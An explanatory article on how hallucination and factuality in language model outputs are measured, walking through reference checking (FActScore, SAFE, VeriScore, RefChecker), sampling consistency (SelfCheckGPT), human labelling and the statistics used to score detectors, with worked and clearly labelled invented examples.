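# Measuring hallucination and factuality in language model outputs with FActScore, SelfCheckGPT and human labels

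## What is being measured, and the three ways of measuring it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by repeatedly predicting which word or word fragment is likely to come next. The result usually reads smoothly whether or not it is true. Researchers call false or unsupported statements in such text hallucinations, and they have three main ways of measuring them. They can check the text against a reference such as Wikipedia, ask the model the same question again to see whether the answer changes, or have people judge the text.

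These approaches can disagree about the same few sentences. Here is an invented biography of an invented person, of the kind a model might write:

> Berit Malvoy was born in Bergen in 1931. She studied medicine in Oslo. She kept bees.

Each sentence contains roughly one piece of information, which makes it an atomic claim. Suppose that Malvoy's encyclopedia article gives the same birthplace and year but says she studied in Copenhagen, and that no source mentions bees. Someone who checks the biography against the article will mark the first claim as supported and reject the other two. Now suppose someone asks the model for the biography ten more times. Every version says she was born in Bergen in 1931 and studied in Oslo, a likely guess for a Norwegian doctor, but none mentions bees. A consistency test therefore passes the false claim about Oslo and flags only the claim about bees. A human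 annotator with a search engine finds the Copenhagen degree and marks the Oslo claim as false, but finds no evidence either way about the bees and does not mark that claim as false.

| Claim | Check against the article | Consistency across samples | Human annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Bergen in 1931 | accept | accept | accept |
| Studied medicine in Oslo | reject | accept | reject |
| Kept bees | reject | reject | accept |

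The consistency test and the annotator both give a hallucination rate of one in three, but they flag different claims. The annotator's verdict also depends on the instructions. If told to reject any claim that couldn't be confirmed, the same person would have agreed with the encyclopedia check.

### What counts as a hallucination

Defined broadly enough to cover most of the research, a hallucination is a statement in a model's output that is false or that the relevant source does not support. This definition includes failures of both factuality and faithfulness. Factuality is agreement with the world, or with a source that stands in for it. Faithfulness is agreement with a document the model was given, whether or not that document is accurate. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document states that Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually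 correct but unfaithful to the document.

The distinction became important in research on automatic summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent what is in the document, from extrinsic ones, which add something from outside it. In one of their examples, a model summarising an article about London's mayoral election added the year, 2016. The article never gave the year, but it was correct. Maynez and colleagues called such an addition a factual hallucination and were willing to accept it in a good summary. It was a rare kind of luck, though. More than 70% of the one-sentence summaries they studied contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. (The systems are long obsolete, so only the distinction carries over to current models.)

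Other papers define hallucination differently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) treats hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, while *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input. Under the *HalluLens* definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, even after the 2024 Paris games. The paper classes this outdated answer as a failure of factuality. It argues that the distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Declining to answer reduces a model's hallucinations without making it better informed, whereas access to newer documents can improve its factuality.

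This definition is hard to apply because outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it, and also ask about things that do not exist. Much of the measurement still depends on a reference text.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to combine the rival definitions into one. An evaluator has to specify a reference world, the part of it that the model can see, and a rule for which source wins when sources conflict. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and an output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their example, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply contradicts the passage but is correct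 about the real world, so whether it counts as a hallucination depends on which of the two the evaluator chose as the reference.

How unknown claims are treated affects the numbers just as much. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the claim about Malvoy's bees is unknown and does not count as a hallucination. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the best-known method of reference checking, labels both contradicted and unmentioned claims "not supported". This choice alone moves the biography from one bad claim in three to two in three. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) blames inconsistent definitions for much of the difficulty of comparing published rates.

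### Three comparisons, three quantities

Reference checking compares each claim with a knowledge source, the body of text that the evaluator chooses to trust. It measures factual precision, the share of claims that the source supports, so the result depends on the source's coverage. For example, when Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, they found support for three.

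Sampling consistency compares a text with other answers that the same model gives to the same prompt. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) turned this idea into a widely used detector. The method requires no outside source and directly measures how stable an answer is.

Human labelling compares a text with a person's judgement, which depends on the evidence and instructions they have. The label may be the best available stand-in for the truth, but it can still be wrong.

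Support in a source, stability across samples and a person's verdict are different quantities. They are often correlated, because a model with little information about something tends to give varying answers. Kalai and colleagues asked an open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. A consistency test would work well in that case. They also asked the model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. With only two different answers, many pairs of samples would agree on a wrong number. So when a detector (any automatic method that scores text or claims for hallucination) matches human labels in a study, one quantity predicts another on that set of texts, but the link may be weaker on other texts.

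### How to score a detector

Suppose people label 100 claims and judge 20 to be hallucinated, so the base rate is 20%. A detector flags 15 of those 20 and wrongly flags 8 of the 80 correct claims. Its catch rate, which many papers call recall, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false-alarm rate is 8 out of 80, or 10%.

The detector is right about 87 claims, an accuracy of 87%, but a detector that never flags anything would score 80%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the catch rate and the share of correct claims left unflagged, which gives (75 + 90) / 2 = 82.5%. A detector that flags nothing or everything would score 50%.

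Precision, the share of flagged claims that really are hallucinated, matters to anyone who has to act on the flags. Here it is 15 out of 23, or 65%. The F1 score, common in this literature, is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate, here 0.70. Precision depends heavily on the base rate of hallucination. If the same detector checks 1,000 claims of which only 20 are hallucinated, it still catches 15, but its 10% false-alarm rate now produces 98 false alarms, so only 13% of its flags are right.

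Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off for flagging a claim. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, measures a detector's performance without a chosen cut-off. The curve plots the catch rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off, and the area under it equals the chance that a random hallucinated claim scores higher than a random correct one. Suppose two hallucinated claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

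The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR or PRAUC) uses precision in place of the false-alarm rate. One common way to compute it is to go down the ranking from the highest score and average the precision at each hallucinated claim. In the example, precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the second, for an average of 0.83, which matches the AUROC by coincidence. If each correct claim is replaced with ten copies, the AUROC stays at 0.83, but the second hallucinated claim now ranks below ten correct ones. Precision there falls to 2/12, which lowers the precision-recall area to 0.58. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for this measure on imbalanced data because a ROC curve can look good even when there are many false alarms.

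Areas under precision-recall curves are not comparable between datasets with different base rates, because random guessing scores the base rate. In the dataset that Manakul and colleagues built, annotators marked 73% of 1,908 sentences as inaccurate, so guessing scores 72.96 out of 100 at finding inaccurate sentences and 27.04 at finding accurate ones. A simple baseline, the average probability that the model assigned to its own words, scored 83.21 on the first task and 53.97 on the second. It covered about the same share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on both tasks, 38% on the first and 37% on the second.

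Skewed data can also make a useless detector look good. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found two metrics that labelled every response in two dialogue datasets as hallucinated. Because the labels in those datasets were heavily skewed, the two metrics' correct verdicts largely overlapped with those of much better metrics.

### Agreement between annotators

The same problem affects human labels. Suppose two annotators each read 100 claims. Both accept 85 and both reject 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each accepts 5 of those, so each accepts 90 in total. They agree on 90% of the claims. But two people who each accepted 90% of claims at random would both accept 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1% (0.1 × 0.1), for 82% agreement.

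Cohen's kappa measures how much of the room above chance the annotators have used:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Kappa is 0.44 here, despite 90% agreement overall, because the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them rejected. Those 15 are the claims that a study of hallucination most needs to get right.

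Kappa can be very low despite high agreement when nearly all the labels are the same. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, a clinical study with eight raters, reports one item with 97% agreement and a kappa of 0.027 (Fleiss' version, for more than two raters). Kappa was this low because the answers varied so little that nearly as much agreement would be expected by chance.

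Kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers, includes a definition that treats each observer as tossing a fair coin, which makes chance agreement 50%. Under that definition, the two annotators above would have a kappa of 0.8 on the same labels. It therefore helps to know the raw agreement, the kappa and the share of claims rejected, but papers often report only some of these. Min and colleagues report raw agreement of 88% to 96%, while Manakul and colleagues report a kappa of 0.595 with three categories of accuracy and 0.748 after merging two of them. Those figures alone are not enough to tell which team's annotators agreed more.

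### Single claims and whole models

A detector's claim-level accuracy is how often it judges individual claims correctly, and its system-level accuracy is how well it estimates a model's overall hallucination rate or its rank among other models. High accuracy at one level does not guarantee high accuracy at the other. If 40 of 100 claims are hallucinated, a detector that flags 30 of the 40 and nothing else is right about 90 claims but reports a rate of 30%, ten points too low. A second detector that flags 20 of the 40 and 20 of the correct claims is right about only 60 claims but reports exactly 40%, because its misses and false alarms cancel out. Min and colleagues saw a milder form of this among their automatic checkers. The one that judged individual claims best tended to overestimate how factual a model was, and a weaker one often came closer to the overall score.

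Cancellation of this kind is fragile, because it depends on the base rate. The rate a detector reports is

reported rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

With the earlier catch rate of 75% and false-alarm rate of 10%, a model that hallucinates in 5% of its claims appears to do so in about 13%, and one that hallucinates in 60% appears to do so in 49%. If both detector rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays correct, but the gap shrinks from 55 points to about 36. If the detector catches fewer of one model's errors than of another's, the ranking can also be wrong.

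Studies of several models or passages often summarise system-level accuracy with a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well their rank orders match. Both run from −1 to 1. Suppose four models have hallucination rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% according to human labels, and a detector reports 12%, 14%, 16% and 58%. Spearman is 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson is only 0.82 because the spacing is uneven. If the detector had reported 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, both correlations would be 1, even though every rate would be 20 points too high. Correlation is therefore enough for choosing between models, but estimating how often a model hallucinates also requires knowing the size of the error.

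## Checking each claim against a reference with FActScore

FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced, checks atomic claims against a reference because a single sentence often mixes true and false claims. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% had both supported and unsupported claims.

For a response y, let A be the list of its atomic claims and C the knowledge source. The response's score is

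f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

where |A| is the number of claims and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. The FActScore of a model M is the average of these scores over the prompts x that it answers:

FActScore(M) = E[ f(M(x)) | M responds to x ]

A response with ten claims therefore counts as much as one with sixty.

The definition assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies, with English Wikipedia as the source, because these assumptions nearly hold there. They still found exceptions. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has the word "inventor" in its title, but its text credits the metal detector, which Fischer patented,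 to Alexander Graham Bell. For the film *Kick*, Wikipedia lists one debut-director award for Sajid Nadiadwala in a table but mentions "various" such awards in a sentence.

### From a biography to a score

In the automatic version, a program cuts the response into sentences and a language model breaks each sentence into atomic claims. For each claim, a search tool picks the five best-matching passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Another language model, the judge, receives the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". The program calculates the share of claims in each response that the judge labels true, then averages the shares over all responses.

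In Min and colleagues' human-labelled data, one sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia lists three television shows in which she supposedly appeared. It breaks into eight claims:

| Human label | Number | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 4 | Garcia has been on several television shows; one of them was *ASAP*; *ASAP* is a television show; its name is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* |
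| Not supported | 2 | Garcia was on *Annika PINTAsera*; she was also on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* |
| Irrelevant | 2 | *Annika PINTAsera* is a television show; so is *Maalaala Mo Kaya* |

The claims marked irrelevant may well be true, but they belong in the biography only if Garcia appeared in those shows. The sentence scores 4/8, or 50%. Without the irrelevant claims, it would score 4/6, or 67%.

Under the annotators' instructions, irrelevant claims should be removed from the biography, but the published scores can be reproduced only by counting those claims in the denominator. Across all of ChatGPT's prompts, 50.0% of the labels were "supported", 27.5% "not supported" and 8.3% "irrelevant", and the remaining 14.2% represented prompts it declined. Dividing 50.0% by the 85.8% it answered gives the published score of 58.3%. Dropping the irrelevant claims would raise this to about 65%, and the score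 of PerplexityAI, a search-based system in the same study, from 71.5% to about 85%. The order of the systems would stay the same, but the gap between these two would grow by more than half.

Suppose the Garcia sentence, which scored 50%, is a whole biography. The same model writes two more, which score 90% and 70%, and declines to write a fourth. FActScore leaves out the refusal, so the model's score is (50 + 90 + 70) / 3 = 70%. If the refusal counted as zero, the average would be 52.5%.

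### The human study of 2023

Min and colleagues first computed the score with human judges. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia articles, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four groups of world regions, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. InstructGPT first split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the results, dividing claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers then compared each claim with Wikipedia. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check.

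InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. These 2023 versions are no longer in use, but some of the patterns in their results still matter for test design. Precision fell steeply for rarer people, in ChatGPT's case from 80% for the most famous to 16% for the most obscure. The same model would therefore score several times higher on a test set of celebrities than on one of obscure people. Claims near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the beginning, which short answers would not have revealed. This is probably because the early claims cover common facts such as nationality and profession, and because one mistake leads to others.

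PerplexityAI's score was surprisingly low, given that it could have copied the right Wikipedia article. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its unsupported claims. Thirteen each contradicted a single sentence in Wikipedia. Finding the error in another seven required reading the whole page, for example to see that an actress's article didn't mention a film. Five were subjective statements, often copied from Wikipedia itself, and three were the annotators' own mistakes. Supported and unsupported sentences had citations at similar rates, 36.0% and 37.6%, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

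### Replacing the annotators with a model

Since $4 a biography is too expensive for routine testing, Min and colleagues also built automatic estimators and compared their scores with the human ones. Some estimators used ChatGPT as the judge, and others used Inst-LLaMA, a small open model trained to follow instructions.

| Judge | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
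| Inst-LLaMA, no passages | 49.6 | 50.5 | 36.8 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
| Inst-LLaMA with passages, plus nonparametric check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |

Without passages, Inst-LLaMA used only what it had learned in training, and it ranked PerplexityAI, the most accurate system, last. With passages, it ranked PerplexityAI above InstructGPT, as the annotators did, but put ChatGPT first. Its scores with passages were off by 14.1 points for InstructGPT, 17.1 for ChatGPT and 0.1 for PerplexityAI.

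The nonparametric check hides each word or word fragment of the claim in turn and uses text from a reference corpus to estimate how likely the hidden piece is. It accepts the claim if the average probability is high enough. The combined estimator accepts a claim only if both Inst-LLaMA and this check accept it. The check helps when a language model relies on learned associations instead of the evidence. Inst-LLaMA accepted the claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, while the nonparametric check rejected it because a passage describes him as Canadian. Adding the check sharply reduced the errors for two systems, to 1.4 and 0.4 points, but sharply increased the error for PerplexityAI, to 9.9 points.

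A strict judge gives better estimates for inaccurate systems, and a lenient one for accurate systems. In a made-up example, a lenient judge wrongly accepts 30% of unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of supported ones. It gives InstructGPT, whose true score is 42.5, a score of 0.9 × 42.5 + 0.3 × 57.5 = 55.5, which is 13 points too high. PerplexityAI makes fewer unsupported claims, so its score of 72.9 is only 1.4 points too high. Now suppose a stricter judge accepts only 10% of unsupported claims but rejects 15% of supported ones. It gives InstructGPT 41.9, which is almost right, and PerplexityAI 63.6, which is about eight points too low.

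Fixed error rates don't fully explain Inst-LLaMA's overestimate for ChatGPT. Any rates that fit its results for InstructGPT and PerplexityAI imply an overestimate of six or seven points, but the actual overestimate was 17. Inst-LLaMA must therefore have made different kinds of mistakes on different systems' prose. Min and colleagues suggest that the best estimator depends on how complex a text is and how closely it resembles human writing.

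The judge that was best at checking single claims often estimated the average score less accurately. The ChatGPT judge's F1 scores for finding unsupported claims were 87.5 on InstructGPT's biographies and 80.2 on ChatGPT's, against 83.2 and 70.5 for the combined Inst-LLaMA estimator. But its overall scores were off by 5.1 and 6.8 points, while the combined estimator's were off by only 1.4 and 0.4. Most of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which inflated its overall scores. The combined estimator's mistakes were more evenly split between accepting unsupported claims and rejecting supported ones, so they largely cancelled out.

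The published claim of an error below 2% holds if each system is scored with the estimator that suits it, but someone testing a new model has no human score to guide that choice. Min and colleagues recommend running both of their best estimators and reporting how well they correlate. The correlation was 0.99 on 6,500 biographies written by twelve models and by people, which is good evidence for the ranking of the systems but not for their absolute scores.

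Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the method so that any model from the sharing platform Hugging Face can split the text into claims or judge them. The original depended on closed commercial models and on old LLaMA weights that had become hard to obtain. They tested open models as judges on the human-corrected claims from 2023. Gemma gave the three systems 48.8%, 60.0% and 67.3%, reasonably near the human scores, while Olmo gave them 67.1%, 78.4% and 82.4%. They chose Olmo for splitting and Gemma for judging, and ran the pair on biographies that ten models had written in 2023.

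GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1% with these open models, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% with the two original estimators. All the correlations between the new and old scores exceeded 0.99, and the order of the ten models was the same except that one original estimator put ChatGPT slightly ahead of GPT-4. Different estimators can therefore produce the same ranking even when their FActScores for a model differ by 23 points.

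### What the score leaves out

FActScore measures only precision, so a model that writes three safe sentences can score higher than one that covers a person's whole life with a few mistakes. In automatic estimates from 2023, GPT-4 and ChatGPT were about equally precise, but GPT-4 made 61 claims per biography and ChatGPT made 37. An omission can also distort a text in which every claim is correct. In Min and colleagues' example, a biography of Mary I of England mentions that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession but omits how she was restored to it and became queen.

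Leaving out abstentions creates a related problem, because a model can score higher while giving fewer correct answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short factual questions to test a model trained to be more truthful, with a measure that also ignores refusals. After the training, the model's accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but its refusal rate rose from 10% to 93% and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Min and colleagues recommend publishing the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score, which would have revealed the problem here.

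The remaining limit is that a claim fails if Wikipedia does not mention it, even if it is true. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims from ChatGPT's biographies of rare and very rare people, and found support for three. One of the three was about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia did not mention. They concluded that Wikipedia's coverage was good enough for this task.

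Newer evidence is less reassuring. Amatya and colleagues checked one set of biographies against both web search results and passages from each person's Wikipedia article. The untrained base model's precision was 35% with the search results and 14% with Wikipedia. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the search results supported. Some of the gap may come from poor retrieval or overly generous verdicts based on web results, but either way, changing the source changed the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

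### SAFE and VeriScore

In 2024, Wei and colleagues changed both the reference source and the scoring formula with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE splits a response much as FActScore does, then rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, for example by replacing "he" with a name. It drops claims that are irrelevant to the prompt and checks the rest with Google, so it can evaluate answers on subjects other than biography.

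SAFE checks claims against only the short snippets on the search results page, though. In a case from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), SAFE rejected the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. The snippets did not show the supporting evidence, which runs to several paragraphs in his Wikipedia article. More searching doesn't always help. SAFE ran five queries per claim, and in another case repetitive and misleading snippets led it to accept that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations.

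SAFE's other change was F1@K, a score that also rewards coverage. If a response contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision P = S / T

recall R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. Take K = 40. A response with 20 claims, 18 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.45, so its F1@K is 0.60. A longer response with 40 supported claims out of 50 has a precision of 0.80 and full recall, and scores 0.89. FActScore would prefer the shorter response.

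Because this recall is only a count, a response can reach K with unimportant facts and still miss the main ones, and padding with trivial claims can raise the score. The choice of K also affects the score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) sets K to the median number of claims across all the models being compared, so one model's score depends on the others. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies by one model with different values of K, its F1@K fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K = 29.

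Song and colleagues mainly objected that FActScore and SAFE try to check everything. SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better", and made four overlapping claims out of one sentence about a museum. Checking everything matters little in a biography, which is nearly all fact, but it unfairly penalises answers that contain advice, opinions or analogies.

VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with enough detail to identify it. The extracting model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns with names without a separate rewriting step. It extracted only 0.03 verifiable claims per sentence from stories written by GPT-4, compared with 2.08 from biographies. Three raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements.

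VeriScore checks a claim by using it as a Google query and giving a language model up to ten results. When people judged 320 claims against such results, they found 55% supported and just under 3% contradicted. The rest were inconclusive. VeriScore puts contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" category, so most claims in it have not been shown to be false. One inconclusive claim was that Japanese people had seen tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The search results never mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, and Song and colleagues could not settle the question after an extensive search of their own.

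A later audit by Amatya and colleagues supports this. Two people labeled 300 claims, half of which VeriScore had accepted and half rejected. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Because it wrongly rejects so many claims, its precision scores are probably too low. Extraction is also unstable, and two runs on the same responses produced identical lists of claims less than half the time.

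VeriScore gives a response without claims a score of zero, whereas FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. Amatya and colleagues trained one model that ended up giving mostly one-word answers. On general factual instructions, its precision was 10% with the responses without claims included and 78% with them excluded.

### Triplets and a third label in RefChecker

In *REFCHECKER*, Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) considered short sentences too loosely defined to be good units. Their method turns a response into triplets of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (Malvoy, studied medicine in, Oslo). It labels each triplet "entailment" if the reference supports it, "contradiction" if the reference conflicts with it, or "neutral" if the reference cannot settle the matter. An evaluator can then see whether a model's claims are mostly wrong or mostly unverifiable, a difference that FActScore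 and VeriScore do not show.

RefChecker also covers faithfulness. It checks responses that a model gives from memory, from documents retrieved from the web, or from a clean document such as an article to summarise. In the last two settings, the reference is the document in the prompt. Hu and colleagues had people label about 11,000 triplets from seven models. The average rate of contradiction was 25% for answers from memory, 13% with retrieved documents and 6% with clean ones.

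Hu and colleagues used the same labels to compare units of different sizes, and smaller units were not always better. Averaged over the three labels, checking whole sentences improved on checking whole responses by about 5 points of F1. Checking short sub-sentence claims of the FActScore kind scored 3.5 points lower than checking sentences, partly because such claims overlap. Triplets beat whole responses by about 10 points, but they lose information that a sentence would keep. Hu and colleagues give the example of (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022.

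Even with a three-way label, a judge may not follow the reference. When Hu and colleagues tried Claude 2 as a judge, it tended to mark neutral triplets as contradictions because it relied on its own knowledge. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) warns more generally that judges may not follow the evidence they are given.

### Newer methods and current use

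Much of the work since 2025 has tried to make the procedure cheaper or faster, or to reduce the errors caused by splitting text into claims. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 checking 400 GPT-4o responses with the original closed-model version of VeriScore. They also trained open models that were free to use, but those took hours. VeriFastScore (2025) is a faster metric based on VeriScore. FaStFact, also from 2025, uses whole web pages as evidence, while SAFE and VeriScore rely on snippets.

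In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) argue against splitting every sentence, because splitting wastes effort on simple sentences and can change the meaning of complex ones. Their method makes a graph of the entities in a sentence, linking any two that share a checkable fact. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the judge checks the sentence whole. Otherwise it checks the links one by one, with the full sentence still in view. The system rewrites any links that the evidence cannot settle as a new, self-contained claim, then searches again for evidence on that claim alone. In the paper's tests, the method had the best average score across five judge models.

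*DeepFact* (2026), which evaluates long research reports, also gives one verdict per sentence. To compare older methods with its own, it combines their claim verdicts for each sentence. With VeriScore, for example, it counts a sentence as unsupported if any claim in it is unsupported. This is stricter than FActScore, which would give the Garcia sentence a score of 50%.

Researchers still use the older methods, usually with newer models. *IUQ* (2026) follows FActScore's procedure with Wikipedia as the source and GPT-4o as the judge, and treats the resulting labels as correct. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run on GPT-5, as its main metric. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) applies FActScore and three similar methods to summaries, and checks each claim against both the original document and the web. OpenAI used FActScore's prompts to report hallucination rates for its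 GPT-5 models. *DeepFact* and other papers still use SAFE as a baseline.

The metrics are also used to train models. Four of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced use FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore to decide which responses to reward, so any flaw in the metric can affect how the model learns to respond.

Scores depend on which method evaluators choose. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, scored the same scientific paragraphs with OpenFActScore and VeriScore. They used VeriScore's claim extractor for both, so differences in splitting could not affect the result. The correlation between the scores was only 0.22. They attributed this mainly to the evidence, because OpenFActScore checked claims against a survey paper on the topic and VeriScore checked them against recent web pages. The two scores also treat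 length differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

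## Checking a model against its own samples with SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT compares a model's answers only with one another, so its scores don't depend on what Wikipedia covers or what a search engine returns. Manakul and colleagues designed it for models such as ChatGPT, which gave users text but not the probability of each token.

The method assumes that a model will repeat facts it has learned well each time it is sampled, while details it invents will vary. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data probably mentioned him many times. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so the model may pick a different one each time. The assumption fails for errors that a model repeats in every answer, like the one about Malvoy's studies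 in Oslo.

### From one answer to a score

The model first writes the main answer, the one to be checked. Manakul and colleagues generated this answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. They then generated 20 more answers, called samples, by giving the model the same prompt at temperature 1, where it draws each word at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

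A program compares each sentence of the main answer with each sample and averages the results into a score for that sentence. The score is near 0 when the samples agree with the sentence and near 1 when they don't. The passage's score is the average of its sentence scores.

Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of making the comparison. The most accurate was to prompt a language model with a sample and a sentence and ask whether the sample supports the sentence. With N samples, the score of sentence i is

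S_prompt(i) = (1 / N) × Σ xₙ, summed over the samples

where xₙ is 0 if the judge answers "Yes" for sample n, 1 if it answers "No" and 0.5 if it answers anything else.

A cheaper version uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A small model trained for this task reads the sample and the sentence, then produces a raw score z_e for entailment and z_c for contradiction. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction:

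P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

S_NLI(i) = (1 / N) × Σ P(contradiction), summed over the samples

Suppose the invented biography of Berit Malvoy also says "She moved to Tromsø in 1960", and that we have five samples to check it against. The NLI values are made up but typical of what the formula would give.

| Sample's account of the move | Judge's answer | Prompt value | NLI value |
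|---|---|---|---|
| To Tromsø in 1960 | Yes | 0 | 0.05 |
| To Trondheim in 1960 | No | 1 | 0.95 |
| To Tromsø in 1972 | No | 1 | 0.95 |
| None | No | 1 | 0.50 |
| None | No | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Average** | | **0.80** | **0.59** |

Four of the five samples don't support the sentence, so the prompt version scores it 0.8. The NLI score is lower because of the two samples that don't mention a move. The prompt version counts them fully against the sentence, but the NLI version can score them near 0.5 because its formula leaves out the model's third raw score, for "neither". Both versions can therefore flag a true detail that most short biographies would leave out, such as Malvoy's beekeeping.

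The other three versions rely on older techniques. BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by comparing numerical representations of their words. SelfCheckGPT finds the sentence in each sample that is most similar to the one being checked, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1. However, two sentences that differ only in a date can still get a high similarity score.

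The question-answering version turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers each question twice, once from the main response and once from a sample, and the score rises with the share of answers that don't match. Questions count for less when a text doesn't contain the answer.

The n-gram version counts the words, or short sequences of words, in all the samples and the main answer. It worked best with single words, scoring each sentence by its rarest one. A sentence containing "Tromsø" gets a high score if that word rarely appears in the samples. Scores in this version can exceed 1. *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, adds together the counts of words with very similar meanings, so an unusual synonym looks less like a new claim.

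### The 2023 validation

To test these versions, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators labelled 761 of the 1,908 sentences as having major inaccuracies, 631 as having minor ones and 516 as accurate. That version of GPT-3 is long retired, so the results are evidence about the method rather than any current model.

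All numbers in the table below are multiplied by 100. The first three columns of numbers give areas under the precision-recall curve, and the last gives the Pearson correlation between a method's passage scores and the human scores.

| Method | False sentences | Major errors, harder subset | True sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's probability for its least likely word | 87.5 | 35.9 | 50.5 | 57.8 |
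| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Rarest single word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

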